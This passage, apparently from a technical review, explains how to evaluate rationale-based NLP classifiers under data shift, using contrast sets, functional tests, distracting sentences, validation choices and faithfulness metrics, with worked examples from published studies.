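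For all three designs, it helps to know whether only the inputs have changed or also their relationship with the label. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) tests this on card transaction records. It uses a classifier to distinguish the training period from a later one, first with the transaction features alone and then with the fraud label added. If adding the label improves accuracy, the relationship between features and label has changed. Accuracy was about 70% either way, so the test found no sign of such a change, although more than half of the features had shifted in every later period.

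The same method could work on beer reviews if the relevant sentences have been identified in both datasets. Adding the smell score to the smell sentence should not help a classifier tell old reviews from new. If it does, reviewers in the two datasets probably score smell differently, and the test set is unsuitable. Adding the score to the verdict sentence should help, because otherwise the shift has left that cue intact. A null result is weaker evidence than a positive one, since the classifier may be too crude to detect a change in the text.

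### Contrast sets and consistency

A contrast set is a test example and one or more slightly edited versions of it, which usually have a different label. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) made contrast sets for ten datasets, including IMDb, in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. In one negative review, they changed a complaint that the film "fails miserably" to connect with its audience into praise for a deep connection, altered a few related phrases, and relabelled the review as positive. Most of the review stayed the same, including any accidental cues.

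An editor could rewrite the smell sentence in the beer review so that the beer smells of wet cardboard, change the smell label to negative, and leave the verdict and the palate sentence unchanged. A model that reads only the palate sentence will give both versions the same label, so it will get exactly one right. The edit also identifies words that decide the label, so the evaluator can check whether the rationale contains them. But the palate sentence begins "similar to the aroma", so the editor would have to change that phrase too, or the review would contradict itself.

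The usual measure is contrast consistency:

$$\text{consistency}=\frac{\text{sets in which every prediction is correct}}{\text{all sets}}$$

The model that reads only the palate sentence has an accuracy of 50% and a consistency of 0. Gardner and colleagues wrote one edited version of each of 488 IMDb reviews. A fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, scored 93.8% on the original test set and 84.2% on the edited reviews, with a consistency of 77.8%.

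These three figures also show how the model failed. If both accuracies held for the same 488 reviews, the model would have got exactly one version right in about 22% of pairs and both wrong in practically none. (The calculated share with both wrong is −0.2%, probably because the 93.8% is for the full original test set.) Since there are only two labels and the edit reverses the correct one, getting exactly one version right means predicting the same label for both. So in nearly all the failures, the edit didn't change the prediction, as one would expect of a model that relies partly on the words the editors left alone.

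Consistency is hard to compare between models with different accuracies. Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, work out the possible range. For $n$ pairs and $a$ correct predictions out of $2n$, the number of consistent pairs $c$ satisfies

$$\max(0,a-n)\le c\le\lfloor a/2\rfloor$$

With 100 pairs and 150 correct predictions, at least 50 and at most 75 pairs are consistent. If all arrangements of the correct answers are equally likely, the probability of exactly $c$ consistent pairs is

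$$P(c\mid a)=\frac{\binom{n}{c}\binom{n-c}{a-2c}2^{a-2c}}{\binom{2n}{a}}$$

Relative consistency is the sum of these probabilities up to the observed $c$. For five pairs and eight correct predictions, there are 45 ways to place the correct predictions, of which 40 give three consistent pairs ($c = 3$) and five give four ($c = 4$). A model with three consistent pairs has a relative consistency of 40/45, or 89%, and one with four has 100%.

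The two measures can rank models differently. In an example by Johnson and Marasović with 100 pairs, a model with 65% accuracy and 45% consistency has a relative consistency of 93.0%, while one with 75% accuracy and 55% consistency has only 37.1%. The second model is better to use, but the first gets more pairs right than expected from its accuracy. The calculation treats all examples as equally difficult, which they aren't, so relative consistency is best read as a rough adjustment.

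Most edits took one to three minutes, so 1,000 would take about 17 to 50 hours. Gardner and colleagues recommend that the people who designed the dataset write the edits without looking at a model's predictions, so that they don't target one model's quirks. They stress that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". A low score shows that the model makes mistakes near these examples, but a high score can't rule them out, since nobody can write every possible edit.

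### Functional tests and distracting sentences

Functional tests use constructed sentences instead of real texts, which gives researchers more control. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a tool that generates large numbers of short test sentences from templates. For instance, the template "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}" produces "I didn't love the food" and many variants. The measure is the failure rate, the share of cases in which the model doesn't behave as it should. One commercial sentiment model failed 76.4% of the cases from this template.

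CheckList has three kinds of test. A minimum functionality test has a correct label for each sentence, as in the negation example. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the prediction, such as replacing one city with another, and the same commercial model failed 20.8% of those. A directional test makes a change with a predictable effect. For example, adding "You are lame" to a complaint to an airline should not make the predicted sentiment more positive. Invariance and directional tests do not need labelled data.

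Functional tests can reveal large differences between models that score similarly on ordinary data. BERT and RoBERTa, another pretrained model, scored 92.7% and 94.8% on a standard sentiment dataset. On sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", BERT failed 84.8% of the time and RoBERTa 7.2%.

RoBERTa also failed 81.8% of cases with short neutral sentences, but its training data had only positive and negative labels. Ribeiro and colleagues counted a prediction as neutral if the probability of "positive" lay between one third and two thirds. Training on only those two labels did little to encourage such probabilities, so this result may reflect the scoring rule as much as any inability to recognize neutral sentences.

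Short sentences cause an additional problem for select-then-predict models. The sentence about the plane has ten words. A generator limited to 10% of the input can select only one of them, and no single word conveys that the plane turned out fine. A generator that always selects ten consecutive words passes on the entire sentence, so the test cannot measure selection. Evaluators should write longer templates or place the test sentence inside a full review.

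Adding a distracting sentence tests selection more directly. Chen and colleagues add text to the input at test time, without using the model they are testing to choose it. In the beer example, the evaluator could append a sentence about a different beer that smelled terrible. The original beer's label stays the same, so a good generator should ignore the added sentence, and the evaluator can count how often it selects that sentence instead. Chen and colleagues found that results depend on the wording and position of the added text, so one fixed sentence at the end of every review is not enough.

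### Which data to tune on

Every design leaves open how to choose the model's settings before the test, such as the penalty weights and the number of training rounds. These choices can decide the outcome. For example, one version of a film-review classifier might read only the text. It is right 98% of the time on the 60% of reviews where the text is clear, and 65% of the time on the other 40%. A second version does the same on clear reviews but follows the injected mark on unclear ones.

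| Validation data | Text only | Mark in unclear cases |
|---|---|---|
| Mark right in 80%, as in training | 84.8% | 90.8% |
| Mark right in 50% | 84.8% | 78.8% |
| Mark right in 20%, as in the test | 84.8% | 66.8% |

An evaluator who tunes on in-distribution data will choose the second version, which loses 24 points in the test. Tuning on validation data with the correlation removed will lead them to choose the first version instead.

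Chang and colleagues chose the penalty weights, the number of training rounds and several other settings by accuracy on the validation set with a strength of 0.5. That set reflected the knowledge that the mark was unreliable, although it didn't copy the test distribution. This weakens the support for their claim that the method can exclude unwanted features without knowing the pattern in advance. It also makes the MMI model's failure more convincing, because the model still selected the mark in 78% of test reviews even though the tuning favoured settings that ignore it.

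Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, studied this problem with nine training methods on seven image datasets. They compared three ways of choosing settings:

- Training-domain validation uses held-out examples from all the training environments. It assumes that the test data will be similar.
- Leave-one-domain-out validation trains on all but one environment, measures accuracy on the one left out, and repeats this for each environment. It assumes that the test environment is another draw from the same population of environments.
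- Oracle validation uses examples from the test distribution. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this a valid way to benchmark methods, and they limited it to 20 trials per method with no early stopping.

Their most relevant dataset is Colored MNIST, in which the colour of a handwritten digit is a misleading cue, much like the punctuation mark. The table compares ordinary training with invariant risk minimization, the method that inspired the three-network approach.

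| How settings were chosen | Ordinary training | Invariant risk minimization |
|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Oracle | 58.5% | 70.2% |

The invariant method had a large advantage only when its settings were chosen on the test distribution, and none with training-domain validation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete, and that researchers should clearly label oracle results. By this standard, the validation set in the punctuation experiment lies between the first and third options.

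Leave-one-domain-out validation wouldn't have worked there with only two training environments. Holding one out leaves a single environment, where the environment label carries no information and the invariance penalty disappears, so an evaluator would need at least three.

Penalizing variation between environments can also fail. In the worked example, the version that uses the mark scores 94.8% in the first training environment and 86.8% in the second. Its mean minus one standard deviation is 90.8 − 4.0 = 86.8, still higher than the text-only version's 84.8. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, tried a similar rule on images. The rule first kept the 16 best of 64 settings by ordinary validation, then chose the one with the highest mean minus standard deviation over held-out environments. On 14 new test environments, the average gain was 0.097 percentage points,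 with a 95% interval from −0.685 to 0.960.

An earlier stage of the same study included product reviews from four domains. A score that weighted the mean and the worst held-out domain equally did slightly worse than ordinary validation, by 0.344 points, and needed three training runs per setting instead of one. Zaveri doesn't take this as proof that such rules never work. The product domains also weren't built to reverse a spurious correlation, the case where the choice of validation data should matter most.

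Other recent results suggest that choosing settings by ordinary validation often loses little performance under milder shifts. *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) reports that in five of six searches, the setting with the best in-distribution validation score was not the best on at least one out-of-distribution test set. Most of the losses were small, though, and for polyp images the setting chosen this way was still the best on average over three such sets.

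Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models on two image datasets and three language tasks to measure the effect of tuning on the test set. This tuning inflated scores, but often by less than other sources of noise, and the ranking of models barely changed as long as every model was tuned in the same way. Comparing a model tuned on the test set with one tuned on validation data was unfair. However, their validation and test sets came from the same distribution, so the finding doesn't justify tuning on a shifted test set. On Colored MNIST, oracle validation raised the invariant method's score by 18 points and ordinary training's by only 6.5, even though both were tuned in the same way.

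There is still no agreement on which data to use for tuning. *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognizing human activities from sensor data, mainly uses training-domain validation and also reports oracle results. It warns that training-domain validation may not carry over to new domains and that oracle selection leaks information. Joshi and colleagues tune only on in-distribution data. That seems the best default for a main result, because in practice someone tuning a model may not yet know what will change. Results tuned on decorrelated data are worth adding under a separate label, since they show whether a good setting exists. In either case, every model should get the same validation data and the same number of trials.

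### Checks before use

The labels must still be correct after the shift. Gardner and colleagues checked this by having people who hadn't written the edits label at least 100 original examples and their edited versions in four datasets. For IMDb, human accuracy was 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edits, so confusing edits don't explain BERT's ten-point drop. For Quoref, a reading comprehension dataset, human performance fell from 95.2 to 88.4, which explains part of the model's drop. Label errors lower consistency more than accuracy. If 5% of the original labels and 5% of the edited labels are wrong, but never both in the same pair, a perfect model has 95% accuracy but only 90% consistency.

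Test texts should not appear in the training data, even in altered form. The usual version of Rotated MNIST makes its environments by rotating the same 1,000 digits by different angles. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz regarded this as leakage and gave each environment its own digits. The equivalent mistake with text is to put a review in the training set and its edited version in the test set.

Pretraining makes overlap harder to rule out. The IMDb reviews have been public since 2011, and recent work on rationales compares its methods with large language models, as Liu and colleagues do with Llama 3.1. The pretraining data for such a model may include the test reviews or discussions of them. Newly written edits reduce this risk until someone publishes them. If the test set is meant to come from a later period, its reviews must postdate the pretraining data, so reviews from 2018 would not qualify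 for a model pretrained on text from 2024.

The full-text baseline should have the same architecture as the model under test. Because both parts of FRESH are BERT models, Zhao and colleagues compare it with a full-text BERT. They compare HardKUMA and SPECTRA with a full-text recurrent network. If the architectures differed, an improvement due to a better language model could be mistaken for one due to better rationales.

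Finally, the evaluator should repeat the training with several random seeds. Zhao and colleagues average over five. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated their whole study three times with new settings, initial weights and data splits, because one method can beat another through a lucky search for settings. Repetition is probably more important for select-then-predict models than for most, because they can start selecting the wrong sentence early in training and never correct it. Chang and colleagues note that several random starts helped to avoid poor solutions. However, repeating the training doesn't remove the uncertainty from a small test set. With 488 contrast pairs, a consistency of 77.8% has a 95% margin of error of about 3.7 points, so a difference of two or three points between models could easily be due to chance.

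## Running the tests on new domains and with distracting sentences

Two large experiments from 2022 applied these tests to select-then-predict models. Chrysostomou and Aletras tested trained models on reviews from other domains, while Chen and colleagues added a misleading sentence to the original texts. In both experiments, the select-then-predict models often did about as well as full-text models or better, but sometimes they failed badly.

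### Training on one kind of review and testing on another

Chrysostomou and Aletras used six review datasets in two groups of three. The first group has positive and negative labels and consists of SST (the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, single sentences from film reviews), IMDb film reviews and Yelp restaurant reviews. The second has Amazon reviews of digital music, pantry products and musical instruments, and adds a neutral label. They trained models on each dataset and tested them, without retraining, on the other two in its group. This gives 12 transfer pairs, and each score is an average over five random seeds.

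The scores are macro F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each label. This matters for the Amazon data, where about 94% of the music test reviews are positive. A classifier that always predicted "positive" would have an accuracy of 94% on them but a macro F1 of only 32.

The table shows the film and restaurant pairs. HardKUMA's full-text counterpart is an LSTM (a recurrent network), and FRESH's is BERT. FRESH selects words here by scaled attention, which multiplies BERT's attention weight for each word by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight.

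| Trained on → tested on | Full-text LSTM | HardKUMA | Full-text BERT | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST → IMDb | 71.9 | 65.7 | 84.3 | 81.8 |
| SST → Yelp | 68.7 | 67.7 | 87.9 | 88.1 |
| IMDb → SST | 77.5 | 73.6 | 85.8 | 80.9 |
| IMDb → Yelp | 41.0 | 47.2 | 91.0 | 87.8 |
| Yelp → SST | 80.4 | 72.4 | 86.8 | 59.3 |
| Yelp → IMDb | 84.5 | 73.3 | 88.6 | 78.0 |

On the six Amazon pairs, HardKUMA stayed within 1.6 points of the LSTM, and FRESH scored 0.7 to 5.5 points below BERT. Over all 12 pairs, HardKUMA did not differ significantly from its full-text counterpart in nine. FRESH did not differ significantly in five when it used its best attribution methods, scaled attention and DeepLift. (DeepLift scores words by comparing the network's activations with those for a reference input.)

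Models trained on Yelp did worst. FRESH scored only 59.3 on SST, where guessing would score about 50. One possible reason is the change in rationale length. Chrysostomou and Aletras set FRESH's rationale length to the average for the dataset under test, so a predictor that had learned from about 15 words of each Yelp review received only about three words of each SST sentence. But HardKUMA selected even fewer words from those sentences and still scored 72.4, so length probably isn't the whole explanation. Chrysostomou and Aletras suggest that HardKUMA learned more domain-specific information from Yelp because Yelp's training set is so large, with 476,000 reviews compared with 6,920 sentences in SST.

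An evaluator can separate the performance lost to the shift from the performance lost by reading only a rationale by checking how much the gap to the full-text model grows. On Yelp's own test set, HardKUMA was 3.6 points behind the LSTM. The gap grew to 8.0 points on SST and 11.2 on IMDb. FRESH's gap grew from 2.9 points to 27.5 on SST and 10.6 on IMDb. When FRESH was trained on SST, its gap was 2.4 points on SST and 2.5 on IMDb, so moving to longer film reviews lowered its performance barely more than BERT's.

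### What a non-significant difference means

Counting the pairs without a significant difference makes the results look more reassuring than they are. HardKUMA's 3.9-point deficit from IMDb to SST was significant, but its larger 6.2-point deficit from SST to IMDb was not, because its scores varied widely between runs. Chrysostomou and Aletras report a standard deviation of 15.1 points for HardKUMA from SST to IMDb, compared with 0.9 for the LSTM.

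A confidence interval makes the uncertainty visible. For two models with $n$ runs each, it is

$$(\bar F_1-\bar F_2)\pm t\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2+s_2^2}{n}}$$

where $\bar F_1$ and $\bar F_2$ are the mean scores, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations, and $t$ comes from the t-distribution. From SST to IMDb, the square root gives a standard error of 6.8 points. With $t$ at about 2.8, the 95% interval runs from HardKUMA being 25 points worse to its being 13 points better. These five runs are compatible with a serious failure.

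From music to musical instruments, the LSTM scored 54.2 and HardKUMA 53.3, with standard deviations of 1.1 and 1.2. The interval for the difference runs from HardKUMA being 2.6 points worse to 0.8 points better. An evaluator who had decided beforehand to accept a loss of up to three points could reasonably call the two models equivalent on this pair. Five seeds can therefore be enough for a stable model, but not for one whose runs vary as much as HardKUMA's did when trained on SST. These intervals cover only the variation between training runs, and using a different sample of test reviews would add more.

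The count for FRESH is less certain. A standard two-sample t-test on the published means and standard deviations reproduces the nine non-significant pairs for HardKUMA. For FRESH with scaled attention or DeepLift, it finds only two (SST to Yelp, and pantry products to instruments), while the paper reports five. The paper may have used a different form of the test. Several scores for integrated gradients, another attribution method, are identical to those for scaled attention or DeepLift, including the standard deviations, which looks like a copying error. This makes it hard to rely on the paper's finding that integrated gradients works much better with continuous spans than with scattered words.

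Matching a full-text model also means little if the full-text model has failed. When trained on IMDb and tested on Yelp, the LSTM scored 41.0 and HardKUMA 47.2. The Yelp test set has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, so both scores are below the 50 or so expected from guessing. This transfer still counts as one of HardKUMA's nine successes. BERT scored 91.0 on it, so the reviews were not unusually hard to classify.

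### Rationale length in the new domain

The number of words HardKUMA selects is not fixed in advance, and its training data still affects that number in a new domain. Trained on Yelp, it selected 7.4% of the words in Yelp reviews and 4.7% in the longer IMDb reviews, which is about 11 or 12 words per review in both datasets. Trained on SST, it selected more than half of each SST sentence and 39.5% of each IMDb review.

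In an IMDb test review of average length (247 words), HardKUMA selected about five words when trained on IMDb, 12 when trained on Yelp and 98 when trained on SST. If a person had highlighted 25 words of such a review, the five-word rationale could have a recall of at most 20%, and the 98-word rationale a precision of at most 26%. Comparing these models by their overlap with human highlights would therefore partly measure how many words they select.

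Rationale length can also vary greatly between runs. For SST-trained models on IMDb, the share of the review selected had a standard deviation of 33.5 percentage points, so some runs must have selected a small part of the review and others most of it. This probably contributed to the wide spread in their F1 scores. Evaluators should report the rationale length for each run on each test set. Fixing the length at the target dataset's average, as Chrysostomou and Aletras do for FRESH, makes models easier to compare but uses information about the new domain that a deployed model might not have.

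The words a model relies on most also depend on its training domain. One pantry review reads "Delicious and at a good price", followed by a recommendation. The BERT model trained on pantry reviews relied most on "delicious", while models trained on music and instrument reviews relied most on "good" and "would recommend". All of these words support a positive label, so a model in an unfamiliar domain can rely on reasonable words and still miss the most specific evidence.

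### Faithfulness scores need a random baseline

Chrysostomou and Aletras also measured sufficiency and comprehensiveness for post-hoc attribution, applied to the full-text BERT models. They normalized both scores by how far the prediction falls when the model receives an empty input. Let $\hat y$ be the label predicted from the full text $x$, $R$ the rationale, $x_{\setminus R}$ the text without it and $0$ the empty input. Sufficiency is then

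$$\text{Suff}(R)=1-\max\big(0,\;p(\hat y|x)-p(\hat y|R)\big)$$

$$\text{NormSuff}(R)=\frac{\text{Suff}(R)-\text{Suff}(0)}{1-\text{Suff}(0)}$$

and comprehensiveness is

$$\text{Comp}(R)=\max\big(0,\;p(\hat y|x)-p(\hat y|x_{\setminus R})\big)$$

$$\text{NormComp}(R)=\frac{\text{Comp}(R)}{1-\text{Suff}(0)}$$

Higher scores are better for both measures. In the earlier beer example, a full-text classifier assigned "positive" a probability of 0.95 on the whole review, 0.90 on the smell sentence alone and 0.35 on the review without that sentence. Suppose it assigns 0.25 on an empty input. Then Suff(0) is 1 − 0.70 = 0.30, normalized sufficiency is (0.95 − 0.30)/0.70 = 0.93, and normalized comprehensiveness is 0.60/0.70 = 0.86.

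If the classifier gave the empty input a probability of 0.50, normalized comprehensiveness would be 0.60/0.45 = 1.33, although the score should lie between 0 and 1. If the empty input gets at least as high a probability as the full text, the denominator is zero. An evaluator needs a rule for such cases and should report how often they occur.

Chrysostomou and Aletras averaged each score over the top 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words to avoid depending on a single rationale length. They expected the scores to fall in new domains, but many rose. For models trained on SST, the comprehensiveness of DeepLift rationales rose from 0.25 on SST to 0.27 on IMDb, which might suggest that the explanations were slightly more faithful on IMDb.

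The score for words chosen at random rose more, from 0.19 to 0.23, so DeepLift's advantage over random selection shrank from 0.06 to 0.04. The comprehensiveness of random selection rose in ten of the 12 transfer pairs, while its sufficiency rose in only four.

A likely explanation is that predictions are more fragile in an unfamiliar domain. If the model recognizes only a few useful words, removing words at random does more damage to the prediction, and a random subset of words is less likely to preserve it. This would raise comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency, as happened in most pairs.

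Normalization can enlarge the effect. Suppose removing random words lowers a probability from 0.95 to 0.88 in the training domain and from 0.80 to 0.68 in the new one, and the probability for the empty input is 0.25 in both domains. Normalized comprehensiveness then rises from 0.07/0.70 = 0.10 to 0.12/0.55 = 0.22, partly because the probability falls further and partly because the denominator is smaller.

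Chrysostomou and Aletras therefore recommend considering an attribution method in a new domain only if it scores above random selection. Scaled attention met this standard for every pair of training and test domains, but other methods sometimes fell short. For the model trained on instrument reviews and tested on pantry reviews, random selection had a comprehensiveness of 0.27, compared with 0.25 for DeepLift and 0.22 for plain attention.

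The advantage over random selection can be measured as a difference or a ratio, and the choice can change the conclusion. For the model trained on music reviews, scaled attention scored 0.32 against 0.13 for random selection on music, and 0.47 against 0.19 on instruments. The difference grew from 0.19 to 0.28, but the ratio stayed at about 2.5. Reporting both raw scores lets readers calculate either measure.

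These faithfulness scores did not reliably predict which attribution method would work best in FRESH. Chrysostomou and Aletras ranked the methods by each score and by FRESH's performance, and found a significant correlation between the rankings in only four cases. But with five methods per dataset pair, a rank correlation must be around 0.9 or higher to be significant, so the test could easily have missed a moderate one.

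Agreement between models was also poor evidence that a method had found the right words. Integrated gradients and a similar gradient method ranked words much the same way whether the model had trained in the test domain or elsewhere, yet they usually gave FRESH its worst results. The paper interprets low agreement as a sign of less reliance on spurious correlations. Alternatively, these two methods may rank the same uninformative words highly in every model.

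### Adding a sentence that should not matter

Chen and colleagues tested whether a generator can leave out irrelevant text. They used two sentiment datasets (the appearance of beers and the cleanliness of hotels) and three datasets in which the model receives a passage and a claim or question (FEVER for fact verification, and MultiRC and SQuAD for question answering). Their select-then-predict models were SPECTRA and VIB. VIB scores every word or sentence and keeps a preset share of the highest-scoring ones. Both models used BERT, as did the full-text model.

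The tests used three kinds of added text, none of which changes the correct label. Random words and arbitrary Wikipedia sentences lowered scores by only about one or two points. Sentences written to resemble the task lowered them much more. A positive beer review received a sentence such as "The tea looks horrible", and a negative one received praise for the tea. For FEVER, the added sentence was an altered version of the claim, so "Jennifer Lopez was married" led to "Jason Bourne was unmarried".

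The table gives the scores before and after adding a distracting sentence, averaged over placing it at the start and at the end. SQuAD scores are F1 for the answer, and the others are accuracy.

| Dataset | Full text | VIB | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 84.0 → 76.5 |
| MultiRC | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 63.8 → 63.3 |
| SQuAD | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 65.5 → 45.5 |
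| Beer | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | 95.4 → 89.7 |
| Hotel | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | 94.5 → 51.3 |

The beer result is the clearest success for rationales. Adding one sentence about tea lowered the full-text model's score by 34.3 points, to below the 68.9% it would have scored by always giving the most common label. SPECTRA lost 5.7 points and VIB lost 5.8.

Chen and colleagues describe the rationale models as generally more robust on four of the five datasets, based on how far scores dropped. The rationale models compare less favourably on their scores after the distracting sentences were added. On SQuAD, the full-text model lost the most but still had the highest score, and on FEVER it remained slightly ahead of SPECTRA. A model with a lower starting score has less room to drop, so a report should give the scores before and after the addition as well as the drop.

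### Measuring what the generator selected

Two further measures show what happened to the rationales. Gold rationale F1 is the F1 overlap between the rationale and the human highlight, calculated before and after the addition. For SQuAD, which has no human highlights, Chen and colleagues used the sentence containing the answer. The attack capture rate is the average share of the added text that ends up in the rationale:

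$$\text{AR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|A_i\cap R_i|}{|A_i|}$$

Here $A_i$ is the text added to example $i$, $R_i$ is the rationale selected from the altered example, and $N$ is the number of examples. If the generator selects only "horrible" from the four words "The tea looks horrible", the capture rate for that review is 25%. When the generator selects whole sentences, the rate for each example is either 0% or 100%.

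The capture rate also needs a random baseline. A generator that picked sentences at random would capture the added sentence in about 20% of cases for MultiRC and 40% for FEVER, because those were the proportions of sentences selected as rationales. VIB captured it in 35.8% of cases for MultiRC, and in 56% for FEVER when it came at the start of the passage. VIB was therefore more likely than chance to select the misleading sentence. It may still have had an advantage over the full-text model, because its predictor never received the sentence when the generator left it out.

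On hotel reviews, both rationale models lost far more performance than the full-text model. The models had to predict a hotel's cleanliness, and the sentences added to the reviews resembled "My car is very filthy". In a follow-up test, VIB selected the adjective in the added sentence 98.5% of the time when it was "dirty" or "clean", and half the time when it was "old" or "new". The VIB model for beer selected "horrible" or "fabulous" in the sentence about tea only 20.5% of the time.

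The hotel generator appears to have learned to select words about cleanliness regardless of what they described. Its predictor then received "dirty" among a few selected words, possibly without "car" to show that the adjective was irrelevant. The full-text model also received "dirty", but along with "car" and every other comment about the hotel. Reading only a rationale protects the predictor if the generator excludes the misleading word, but strengthens that word's effect if the generator selects it.

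The two rationale measures barely reflected this failure. VIB's accuracy fell by almost 35 points on hotels, while its gold rationale F1 only fell from 23.5 to 22.6. Its capture rate was only 18.4%, roughly what a generator would score by selecting one word from each added sentence. A single word such as "filthy" is enough to mislead the predictor, so an evaluator who uses this test on word-level rationales should also count how often the generator selects the word that points to the wrong label.

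Evaluators should vary the subject of the added sentence as well as its adjectives. Adding a sentence about an ugly or beautiful carpet to beer reviews lowered VIB's accuracy from 93.8% to 83.1%, almost twice the loss from the sentence about tea. An evaluator who had tested only the tea sentence would have overestimated the model's robustness.

The position of the added sentence can matter even more. On SQuAD, VIB fell from 77.1 to 40.9 when the sentence came first, but only to 72.1 when it came last. The average score of 56.5 is far from both. On FEVER and MultiRC, the capture rate declined as the sentence moved towards the end, which suggests that the models had learned to favour early sentences.

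### Separating good selection from good prediction

For FEVER, Chen and colleagues sorted the altered examples by whether the generator selected the highlighted (gold) sentence, the added sentence, both or neither. The added sentence came first in these passages. The table compares VIB with a version also trained on human highlights and gives the share of examples in brackets.

| Sentences in the rationale | VIB accuracy | Accuracy with highlight training |
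|---|---|---|
| Gold only | 91.1% (32%) | 92.4% (11%) |
| Gold and added | 83.3% (34%) | 85.5% (77%) |
| Added only | 73.6% (22%) | 74.1% (12%) |
| Neither | 77.7% (12%) | 68.0% (under 1%) |

Both models did best when the rationale contained the gold sentence and left out the added one. When VIB's rationale contained the gold sentence, its accuracy was almost eight points lower if the added sentence was there too. This suggests that misleading text can hurt the predictor even when it also receives the right evidence.

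The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selection, because the groups contain different examples. Passages in which the generator easily finds the gold sentence may also be easier to classify. An evaluator could measure the effect directly by forcing the added sentence into or out of the rationale for the same passages and running the predictor again.

When VIB selected neither sentence, it was still right in 77.7% of cases. Other sentences in the passage may contain useful evidence, and the claim itself may give some indication of whether it is true. A correct label therefore doesn't show that the rationale contained the highlighted evidence.

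With highlight training, the generator selected the gold sentence in 88% of examples, up from 66%, but it also selected the added sentence in 88%, up from 56%. The added sentences are worded to resemble the claim, so a generator that has learned to look for such sentences will tend to choose them too.

The drops grew on all three datasets where Chen and colleagues tried this:

| Dataset | VIB | VIB with highlight training |
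|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 87.8 → 82.6 | 90.2 → 81.4 |
| MultiRC | 65.4 → 63.6 | 68.7 → 63.7 |
| SQuAD | 77.1 → 56.5 | 86.5 → 56.5 |

These figures support their conclusion that highlight training does not guarantee robustness, but don't show that it made the models much worse on altered text. Scores on altered text are almost the same with and without highlight training, and the larger drops come mainly from better scores on the original text. For the full-text model, highlight training enlarged the drop on FEVER and SQuAD but not on MultiRC.

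Training the generator to ignore inserted sentences worked better. Chen and colleagues added two random Wikipedia sentences to each training passage and penalized the generator for selecting them. On FEVER, the share of examples in which VIB selected the misleading test sentence fell from 56% to 9%, and its accuracy on altered passages rose from 82.6% to 87.0%. The added training sentences were unrelated to the claims, so the generator hadn't simply memorized the form of the attack. It may have learned to recognize text that doesn't belong in a passage. That would not help it reject a sentence about palate in a beer review, because that sentence belongs there as much as the one about smell.

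### Distractors and current language models

Several recent studies of distraction use language models that read the whole input. Their results therefore apply more to the full-text baseline than to select-then-predict models, but they suggest that the baseline is still vulnerable to distraction.

*EXCISE* (Hong, Son and colleagues, 2026) adds a sentence to medical questions that points towards a particular wrong answer. Preventing the model from attending to that sentence restored its original answer. When the method had to identify the sentence itself, it raised accuracy by 16.7 to 22.8 points on questions with distractors and lowered it by 1.5 to 2.1 points on the same questions without them. This resembles selecting a rationale by removing one sentence, and evaluations of rationale models should likewise report the loss on inputs without distractors.

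*Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that reasoning models gave distracting text much more attention when their answers were wrong than when they were right. This correlation doesn't show that distractors cause errors, since harder questions might lead to both more errors and more attention to distracting text. The blocking experiment by Hong and colleagues is stronger evidence of causation because it changes the model's access to the distracting sentence while keeping the question the same.

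Accuracy still depends on the kind of text added and its position. *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?* (2026) added 800 tokens of other text to the relevant evidence. With office boilerplate, accuracy was 62% when the evidence came first, 42% when it was in the middle and 51% when it came last. Averaged over positions, accuracy was 57% with encyclopedic sentences and 42% with text that looked like input for another of the model's tasks. This matches the 2022 finding that sentences resembling the task do more harm than sentences from Wikipedia.

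The emotional tone of distracting text can also affect a model's answers. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) added irrelevant text to posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Negative text changed the probability that GPT-4.1 would find the poster not at fault by 11.85 percentage points on average, compared with 2.57 for neutral text. Evaluators of sentiment models should therefore include neutral additions as a control, because without them it is hard to tell whether a model reacts to the tone of the added text or just to a longer input.

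### Shift over time

Performance usually fell less on later texts from the same source than it did in the worst changes of domain. Zhao and colleagues tested three select-then-predict models and eight attribution methods on six datasets divided by date. The select-then-predict models mostly lost little performance. FRESH with scaled attention generally followed BERT's performance over time. SPECTRA was less stable on FactCheck, a collection of stories labelled as true or as misinformation, where it fell from 50% to about 40%.

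The words in the rationales changed along with the data. On FactCheck, frequent words included "web", "site" and "published" in the earlier period, and "video", "social" and "post" in the latest. The attribution method evidently picked up a change in how misinformation spread, although frequent words alone don't show that it selected the right evidence in each story.

Faithfulness scores were less consistent. Zhao and colleagues divided each score by that of random selection, so a value below 1 means worse than random. Scaled attention scored above 2.16 on Yelp in every period for both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. DeepLift generally failed to beat random selection, and the other methods' scores did not consistently follow the model's accuracy.

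Zhao and colleagues then checked whether sufficiency reliably measures faithfulness. They trained a new classifier on the rationales from each attribution method and compared its predictions with those of the full-text model. On the later Yelp reviews, the predictions matched about 80% of the time with DeepLift's rationales, but only 55% with those of a gradient method that generally had higher sufficiency scores. They conclude that sufficiency is not a trustworthy measure of faithfulness, even on data from the training period.

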